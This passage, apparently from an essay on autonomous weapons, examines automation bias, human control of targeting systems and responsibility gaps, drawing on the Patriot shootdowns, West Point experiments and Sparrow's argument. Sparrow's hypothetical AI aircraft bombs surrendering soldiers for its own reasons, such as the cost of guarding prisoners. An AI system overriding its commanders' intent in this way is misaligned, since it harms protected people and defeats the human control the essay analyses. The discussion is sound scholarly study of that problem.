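- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.

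If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have gone against their training and could have killed them if the missile had been real. The American investigation concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

A Patriot battery also shot down an American fighter during the invasion, killing its pilot. In a third incident, reported by Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American jet, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators had been trained to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack,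 but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or loss of life. But Patriot also fired on two friendly aircraft. Someone who approved all eleven engagements without checking would have been right nine times, so a good record gave little warning of the errors. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

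The Tornado case supports some of what Schwarz says, since a person made the decision to fire and this did not prevent the error. But the published findings do not show that the crew had stopped thinking. They checked the target by the only means they had, and the check failed. The Army was responsible for providing a second source of information and a doctrine that allowed for doubt, and the crew had neither. Fixed classification criteria were enough to cause the problem, without the opaque, data-intensive AI that worries Schwarz.

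People can also do harm by wrongly rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Researchers call the unjustified rejection of automated advice **algorithm aversion**.

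### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people sometimes trust a machine too much or too little, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

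After answering, participants usually saw a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated probability of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it without recognising its limits.

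These percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure all reliance on advice, not only over-reliance. The participants also had good reason to accept help. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing is not obviously biased if she takes advice from a system she believes engineers have tested.

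In their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues counted switches to wrong answers separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
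| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most informative about automation bias, because people can make this error only when the advice is wrong. Its estimate also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and background and beliefs about AI. By this estimate, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

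In the last row, distrust appears to be a much bigger problem than excessive trust, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Judging by the number of trials, the analysis included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. In those rounds, a participant who was right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched at about the same rate either way. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. That may be right, but the cadets had only the researchers' description to go on. If an army overstates how well it has tested a weapon, soldiers who pay attention to these claims will trust the weapon too much.

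The design could detect only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, are more relevant to autonomous weapons. The operator in the tractor case had no prompt to recall the munitions. An experiment in which people must notice an error unprompted during a long, uneventful mission would test her role much better.

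### What Lavender adds

Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It analyses large amounts of data to propose people as possible targets but cannot attack anyone. Early press reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each proposed target. Ethik und Militär's *Humanity in War?* reports that the Israeli military insists Lavender only helps analysts to identify targets and that its use complies with international law.

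Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". Relying on a later *Washington Post* report, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not examine the controversy further. The best evidence would be records of how long analysts spent on each proposal and how many they rejected.

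The case is relevant to autonomous weapons because in both, a person's approval may not amount to control. If an analyst approves nearly everything after a glance, the software has in effect chosen the target, even though a person formally decided. Ethik und Militär predicts that extensive review will be rare, both because operators lack time and because they know they will have to justify themselves if they overrule a recommendation that later proves correct. The article gives no figures on how often this second concern influences operators.

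If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, people did exercise control, but partly by deciding how much uncertainty to accept across many targets. The programmer in the tractor case makes a similar decision when setting the threshold. Such a policy, however carefully commanders choose it, is not enough for writers who require a judgement about each attack.

Faster targeting gives people less opportunity to make such judgements. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of over 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 were support staff who presumably never reviewed a target, but some of the work that Maven replaced may have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

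### Measuring the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to quantify how much a person contributes to what a system does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a measure of causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on the outcome, not whether she deserves blame. The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero.

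Let *Z* be the outcome (attack or hold fire) and *Y* the automation's classification of the object. For a weapon whose operator makes the final choice, the human share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before the automation's recommendation is known, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterward. In the general version of the formula, *Y* stands for all the automation's variables, from its sensor readings to the action it selects. The share is 0 if the automation's output fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of that output.

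Suppose that a system recommends an attack half the time and holding fire the other half, and that the operator departs from 5% of each kind of recommendation. Attacks still make up half of all outcomes, so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome matches it with probability 0.95 and differs with probability 0.05:

$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29$$

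The human share is therefore about 0.29, although the operator had the final say every time.

Douer and Meyer then modelled an ideally rational operator who knows how good the automation is and has some information of her own. Her share of responsibility depends mainly on how well she can tell targets from other objects compared with the automation. If she and the designers weigh the costs of error in the same way, her share falls below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. Even then, her share can rise to between 40% and 50% if she weighs those costs very differently from the designers, because she will follow their system less often.

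The model gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether she must approve each attack or can only veto it, if time pressure is ignored. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Even a rational operator who is neither lazy nor biased contributes less when the system is better than she is, because she relies on it.

The weakness of the measure is that it counts any departure from the recommendation as a human contribution, whatever the reason for it. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise arises inside the system, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from the operator. Real operators get tired and press the wrong button. With balanced recommendations, the formula gives these results:

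| Operator departs from | Human share | Behaviour that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0 | She approves everything unseen, or checks everything and finds no errors |
| 5% of each kind | 0.29 | She catches real errors, or overrides at random |
| 50% of each kind | 1 | She ignores the system and tosses a coin |
| All recommendations | 0 | She always does the opposite |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin does not have full control over an attack in any morally important sense. A careful operator who agrees with a reliable system may have a great deal of control and still score zero. An army could raise the score by making the automation worse, since a rational operator would then rely on it less.

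The measure also misses choices that stay fixed throughout a mission. In the tractor case, the commander's choice of area decided which objects the munitions could meet, but it would add nothing to a score that covers only what happened after launch. A score near zero is therefore a useful sign that the last person in the chain changes very little and that blaming her could be unfair, but a high score does not show that she used her influence well.

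### Training, design and limits on the mission

Those who think human control can work blame its failures on poor training, design and procedures, all of which armies can improve. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue for such improvements in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main risks come from how people use and over-rely on military AI, not from the technology itself.

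The West Point results are the best evidence here that training works, but they do not prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their military education, and the public sample dates from 2022, before AI tools were in wide use. No one randomly assigned cadets to receive or go without the training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could be effective but that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

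Training can also make matters worse. The training the Patriot crew had completed taught them to trust the system. The earlier nine-country results suggest that a little knowledge of AI is associated with more reliance on it, so a short introductory course might be counterproductive. Exercises in which the system is sometimes wrong and waiting is sometimes the right response would address the failure in Kuwait more directly. The British inquiry's findings support that inference, but the inquiry did not test such exercises.

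Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that the most effective interface designs encourage users to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. But operators can't verify a recommendation without information that does not come from the system's own classification. In the tractor case, a live picture would have provided it.

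Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Engineers who eliminate most of a weapon's false matches may therefore make its operator less likely to catch the rest.

Limits on the area and duration of a mission are the least tested remedy, and none of these experiments varied either. If Roff and Moyes are right that a commander can predict more over a small area and a short time, such limits could strengthen her control even when supervision after launch is poor. The Defense Science Board proposed a related measure, safe return corridors, which would keep friendly aircraft away from Patriot's fire without relying on a crew to recognise them. Farmers do not follow assigned routes, so a similar measure to protect them would have to restrict the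 munitions instead. This would put fewer tractors at risk, but an operator without a picture would be no better able to recognise those still at risk.

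## The argument that no one is responsible

Suppose the munition killed the farmer driving the tractor. Several people contributed to his death, but none decided to attack him. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for a death like this, and that armies must therefore not use weapons that cause such deaths. The argument began with a worry about machines that learn, most of which were not weapons.

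### Machines that learn

People are normally responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied this rule to machines. In his account, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, who can learn from it what the machine will do in normal use. A user who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

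Sometimes no one is responsible for an accident. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with a radio delay of 20 minutes. The rover falls into a hole, but nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. He also imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was, and it uses them to avoid ground that looks difficult. If this rover falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

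Matthias expected such cases to multiply. Engineers cannot tell what a neural network has learned by reading the numbers inside it, and can only test how it behaves. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use must make some errors to improve. He called the result a responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible. He called for changes in moral practice and law rather than for giving up the machines, which he thought society could no longer do without.

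The munitions in the tractor case do not fit this description well, because they used a fixed profile and learned nothing after launch. Under Matthias's rule for ordinary machines, responsibility depends on what the manufacturer told the army. If the manufacturer warned in the manual that farm machinery can match the profile, whoever used the weapon over farmland is responsible; otherwise, the manufacturer is. Matthias's responsibility gap would arise if the munitions had revised their profile during the first hour and the revised version then matched a tractor that the original would not have matched.

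### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a paper six years older than Article 36's of the same name, turned the worry into an argument against weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. There is no malfunction. The system has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here. In steps, the argument is:

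1. An army may use a weapon only if there is normally someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody is responsible for what she could neither control nor predict.
3. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict its choices.
4. The commander who sends it into battle does not control its choices either.
5. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
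6. There are no other candidates.
7. Therefore, armies may not use sufficiently autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also gives practical reasons. Somebody must have the duty to spare civilians, and courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to convict.

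Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. It concerns weapons that make choices of their own, a much narrower category than the Geneva definition. His list of existing autonomous weapons includes LOCAAS, an American munition meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as tanks and choose which to attack. He concludes that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery, which also goes astray, and that the problem grows as weapons become more autonomous. The munitions in the tractor case closely resemble LOCAAS, so by his reasoning their commander would be responsible in much the same way as an artillery commander.

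### Whether someone must be responsible for every death

Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths in war, and his condition rules out only weapons that typically cause such deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject even this test and argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly.

The argument starts from ordinary engineering. Every bridge has a **tolerance level**, the degree of reliability it ought to have given its cost, its usefulness and who bears the risk. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. A drug also has a tolerance level, but one bad reaction cannot show whether the drug meets it. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one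 patient in 1,000, only the records of many patients can show whether it exceeds that rate.

Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities decide how reliable the weapon must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part, it might still be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the attack on the civilian. They call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap" and accept that it can exist, but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use.

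This depends on two conditions. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller defend the first condition by comparing policies for a population of 20 million. Two of these policies, E and F, come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
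| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but only by making a million people five times less safe than they were, who could reasonably object. Under G the benefits are unequal, but everyone is at least as safe as under E. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, with replaced soldiers facing no risk and enemy civilians facing less than before.

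This is a good answer to Sparrow if the weapons reduce the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller call whether they do a "deep and difficult question". What the army would have done without the weapons also matters. If the army in the tractor case would have sent crewed aircraft over the same farmland, the munitions may have made the farmer safer. If it would have left the area alone, they exposed him to a new risk, however accurate they were. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons could make governments too willing to go to war.

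Judging whether the munitions were reliable enough would require counting their errors over many attacks in similar surroundings, because the farmer could have been killed even if they met the standard. If the permitted error rate is 1% of attacks, munitions that exactly meet it have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of making at least one error in 20 attacks. Simpson and Müller hope for weapons that tell armoured vehicles from others by their "highly distinctive heat and shape signatures", but the tractor matched the profile in both heat and shape. If nobody had tested the profile against farm machinery, nobody knew whether the weapon met any standard on farmland, and those who approved it without asking may well be to blame.

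### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow excuses programmers for two reasons. First, if they have warned buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. Second, a weapon that learns can make choices its programmers did not foresee. He compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

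Only the first reason could excuse the programmer in the tractor case. It is unclear whether anyone told the commander about the false matches. If someone received the warning and didn't pass it on, that person may have been negligent. An outsider might never discover who it was, but the problem would then be finding the responsible person, and better records would help with that.

It is harder to show that the commander is not responsible. An artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target, and Sparrow agrees that she is still responsible when they do. He thinks it peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon the same way, since its supposed advantage is that it chooses its own targets well. If it does choose, the officer's orders do not determine what it attacks, and it would be unfair to punish her for its choice. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough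 to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a deadly task to someone who lacks the competence for it is negligent, just as letting a learner drive alone is. They accept that some killings by children leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old British boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Unlike Kony's child soldiers, they had not been armed or sent out to kill, so if their parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible.

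The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also holds that commanders can be responsible for what they order, even when a machine carries it out, because he thinks they still have control over whether it does harm. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University and Oxford, emphasises knowledge instead, arguing that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that follows from deploying it.

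Miller's point seems to me the strongest reply to Sparrow's fourth premise.

A commander can predict that an unpredictable weapon will make some errors, even if she cannot predict which ones. If she launches it over farmland anyway, she risks other people's lives, and she can deserve blame for taking that risk even though she did not choose the victim.

Sparrow's intermediate category is also open to doubt. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects his argument on the grounds that its presuppositions are incoherent. One version of the problem is that a weapon able to make real decisions should be responsible for them, while one that only processes inputs makes no decision that could come between a commander and the result. Sparrow would answer that children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. That may be true of children,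 but a weapon that applies a threshold to heat and outline isn't exercising anything like a child's judgement.

These replies still leave a narrower gap in responsibility. Suppose that the engineers tested the weapon thoroughly, the reviewer passed the results on, and the commander had good reason to think the risk to farmers was very small. If a munition then kills a farmer, nobody has been negligent or deserves blame.

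### Human soldiers and ordinary accidents

Human soldiers can also cause deaths for which no one is to blame. A soldier who takes every reasonable care can still mistake a farmer for a fighter, and most people would call the death a tragedy, not a crime. But if the soldier is careless or cruel, there is someone to blame. A munition cannot be careless or cruel, so when it makes an error that an attentive soldier would have avoided, there may be no one to blame unless someone was careless in designing, testing or approving it.

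Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of wrongful deaths and still increase the share for which nobody is to blame. Suppose that human crews would kill ten farmers by mistake, four of them through carelessness, and that autonomous munitions would kill six, one of them through somebody's negligence. Nobody would be to blame for 60% of the deaths caused by the crews and 83% of those caused by the munitions. On a strict reading of Sparrow's first premise, the crews would be the better choice, though the farmers would presumably prefer the munitions. It is hard to see how respect for the farmers could require the option that kills more of them.

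Sparrow's example of a machine that bombs surrendering soldiers is not quite like any human accident, because a crime takes place without a criminal. But the example depends on the machine having motives of its own. A simpler weapon might bomb the same soldiers because it could not recognise a surrender. The question would then be why anyone sent it where soldiers might surrender.

### Punishing the machine

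The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the phrase "no appropriate subject of punishment" for the objection that military robots leave no one to punish. Sparrow worked through the idea of punishing the machine itself. An army could restrain a robot, give it electric shocks or destroy it. This would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

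Even if responsibility does not depend on punishment, and requires only that someone can give reasons for what she did and accept criticism of them, the munition is not responsible. It might store the sensor readings that exceeded its threshold, but it had no view about whether the tractor was worth destroying. The premise that the munition is not responsible is the least disputed of the six, and the Geneva drafts take the same position.

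### Responsibility shared among many people

Miller offers a way to reject the sixth premise, that there are no other candidates. In his account, people act jointly when each does her part towards a shared end that they depend on one another to reach. Each is then responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study images from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are responsible for the killing, although none could have done it alone.

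In the tractor case, the shared goal was to destroy tanks, not to kill the farmer, so joint action alone does not make anyone responsible for his death. Miller therefore adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew a weapon was unpredictable share responsibility for the harm. But if each of six people reasonably lacked some of the information, treating them as a group does not mean that any of them should have known, unless it was someone's job to combine the information.

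Miller's more useful proposal is to create such jobs. An army could require one officer to report every false match to the commanders who use the weapon, and that officer would have to answer for any warning that failed to arrive. This can only prevent future gaps in responsibility. In a Leiden master's thesis, *The Dilemma of Deploying Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, van den Hoek (2023) doubts that assigning roles is enough, because a weapon's behaviour may emerge in ways that nobody can attribute to any one part or person. That is a serious problem for weapons that learn, but less so for one with a fixed profile and a known threshold.

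Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the second premise instead. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right. The driver can answer briefly by explaining what happened, saying that he took care, and acknowledging his part in the death.

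Several people can owe such an answer for the same harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds up a car during a brief gap in the fog, and the owner's new tyres lose their grip. Neither alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for all of it, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. He therefore thinks that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all.

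By this standard the commander, the operator, the programmer, the reviewer and the procuring official probably all owe the farmer's family an answer. That goes some way towards the respect Sparrow demands, but it does not identify anyone to punish, because a person who owes an answer can still avoid blame by showing that he took care, as Kiener's driver can. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, thinks the driver does not have to answer at all, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. The family may also get a short, honest answer from each of the five people and be no clearer about why the farmer died.

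### Accepting responsibility in advance

A commander could also take on the responsibility before the weapon is used. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Her "advance control directive" would authorise a weapon's future actions, which is useful when the weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that nobody stays alert.

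The commander would first have to get to know the system through development, exercises and trials. Simulations could slow down a fast weapon, or speed up a slow one, so that she could examine its decisions at a human pace. She could then issue a directive setting out what it may do, and people could check that directive after an incident.

The medical comparison fails in an important respect. Patients authorise what others may do to them, but a commander authorises what a weapon may do to people who have agreed to nothing, such as the farmer, and she cannot consent on their behalf.

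Accepting blame also does not make it deserved. An innocent man who volunteers to take the blame for a murder is still innocent, and punishing him is unjust. Suppose the commander in the tractor case signed a directive after reading about the false matches, then launched the munitions over farmland without a good reason. She deserves blame because of what she knew and did, and her signature is only evidence of that. If she had no way to find out about the false matches, signing adds nothing to her guilt, but if she could have found out and did not bother, she is at fault for signing carelessly.

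Devitt's own conditions support this conclusion, since she accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The trials and simulations therefore matter more than the directive that follows them. By signing, the commander can still commit herself to explain the attack, to give evidence at an inquiry, or to resign, and it is fair to hold her to that commitment even if she did nothing wrong.

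### The moral crumple zone

When people demand that somebody take responsibility, they can end up blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it.

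The operator in the tractor case is the obvious candidate for blame. A headline could truthfully report that she could recall the munitions, yet omit that she could not see the farmer.

Sparrow saw the same danger for commanders. An army that always holds the commanding officer responsible meets the demand that someone be responsible, but risks punishing her for something she could not control. He concluded that such weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

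A moral crumple zone can exist without a responsibility gap. If the reviewer ignored the test results, the reviewer deserves blame, and blaming the operator instead lets the reviewer escape it. Investigators avoided this mistake after the Tornado shootdown by examining more than the Patriot crew's actions.

### Blame, explanation and redress

People who say that nobody is responsible for the farmer's death could mean that nobody deserves blame, that nobody can explain it, or that nobody will make amends. Philosophers increasingly separate these complaints. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), for example, distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap, only one of which concerns culpability. Meaningful human control would help with some of these problems much more than others.

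Human control would help most with blame. Someone who satisfies the tracing condition and launches the weapon carelessly can fairly be blamed. Sparrow also accepted that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid his problem for a while. He expected armies to abandon the requirement because fighting would become too fast for people and enemies could jam the link to the operator. But no form of control makes anyone blameworthy when everyone has acted well. If a careful commander launches a well-tested weapon and a rare false match kills a farmer, nobody deserves blame, and a rule requiring that someone be blamed anyway would only create another crumple zone.

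**Explanation** depends partly on control and partly on records. Under Article 36's standard, someone would know before the attack why the weapon had suggested that target, and could tell the family afterwards. Other accounts allow attacks without this information. A munition that explodes on its target may destroy its own sensor data, so the army would have the data only if it had been transmitted first. Even complete data may not explain much if the profile is a neural network of the kind that worried Matthias. The family might learn that the tractor scored above the threshold, but not which features produced that score.

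Redress hardly depends on control. Society paid for the loss of the Mars rover even though nobody was at fault, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread such costs. Simpson and Müller think a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. A state could likewise pay the farmer's family, apologise and replace the tractor without finding anyone guilty, and a state with perfect control over every attack could still pay nothing.

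## Who can be held responsible under existing law

The farmer's family could try several legal routes, each requiring different proof. Criminal law applies to individuals and depends heavily on what they knew and intended. Under the law of state responsibility, a government can be held responsible without a soldier first being found guilty. Claims against companies belong mostly in national courts. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) explains to the Dutch government's legal advisers that one attack can give rise to all of these at once.

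### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, or **mens rea**, as well as a prohibited act. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must by default prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

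The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, or against a civilian object if the driver escaped and only the tractor was lost. But the commander directed her attack at tanks, so she is not guilty unless she meant the munitions to hit farmers or at least knew that they would. An honest mistake about the target, even a careless one, is a defence because she lacked the required intent.

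The difficult cases involve recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Continental European law has a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets Article 30 as excluding both, and reports that the ICC confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

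Article 85 of Additional Protocol I sets a wider rule, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and thereby cause death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that reading in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. States that have joined the protocol must prosecute grave breaches in their own courts. The United States and Turkey have not joined.

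If the farmer died, the commander's liability would depend on her state of mind roughly as follows.

| What the commander thought | Rome Statute, Article 30 | Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the munitions to hit farmers | Guilty | Guilty |
| She knew that they would hit a farmer | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| She knew that they might well do so, and accepted it | Not guilty on the usual reading | Guilty |
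| She did not think of it, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The third row covers the callous commander, who read the test results and launched anyway. A national court applying the protocol could convict her of a war crime, but the ICC probably could not.

Error rates make the boundary between the second and third rows harder to draw. Suppose the commander knows that one attack in 100 hits the wrong object. She cannot be aware that any particular launch will go wrong. But over 300 such attacks the chance of at least one error is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so whoever approves the whole campaign can be nearly certain that at least one will hit the wrong object. A court would probably not call this intent to attack civilians. Anyone who plans a large bombing campaign with crewed aircraft can be just as certain of some mistakes.

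### Bo's argument about attacks on civilians

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), the legal scholar Marta Bo examines whether recklessness could close that gap when soldiers use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to help choose targets. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so prosecutors have to treat such an attack as one directed against civilians. On the wider reading of the mental state this crime requires, courts could convict operators who, in Bo's words as quoted by Boutin, "envisage and accept the risk of civilians being attacked".

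According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises Bo's article, even the lower standard would not be met in most situations where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people involved perceive and think about. A person must be aware of a risk to accept it, and an operator who trusts the weapon may never have considered that it could mistake a tractor for a tank.

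Automation bias can therefore work as a defence. The more completely an army persuades its soldiers that a weapon is reliable, the harder it is to convict them of recklessness when it fails. Bo was writing mainly about systems in which a person takes some part in each attack. A commander who releases munitions to operate for two hours receives no later recommendations that she could question, so her case depends on what she knew about the weapon and the farmland when she gave the order. That is easier to prove than what an analyst thought in a few seconds, provided the briefing papers were kept.

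Prosecutors face the same obstacle in cases without autonomous weapons. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed many civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor closed the case the next year because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were at the scene. National law can still punish carelessness, as American military law does with negligent dereliction of duty. But the penalties are much lighter than for a war crime, and the army that fielded the weapon decides whether to bring charges.

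### The operator's power to recall

The operator launched the munitions on orders and had no reason to expect them to attack a farmer. Boutin thinks it could be very difficult to convict operators of war crimes under current law, because they may have too little control over the weapon to form the required intent.

She also failed to recall the munitions. In a later article, Bo asks whether failing to stop an unlawful attack can itself be a war crime. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives an example very similar to the tractor, in which someone programs a weapon to attack a tank and it attacks a bus full of civilians.

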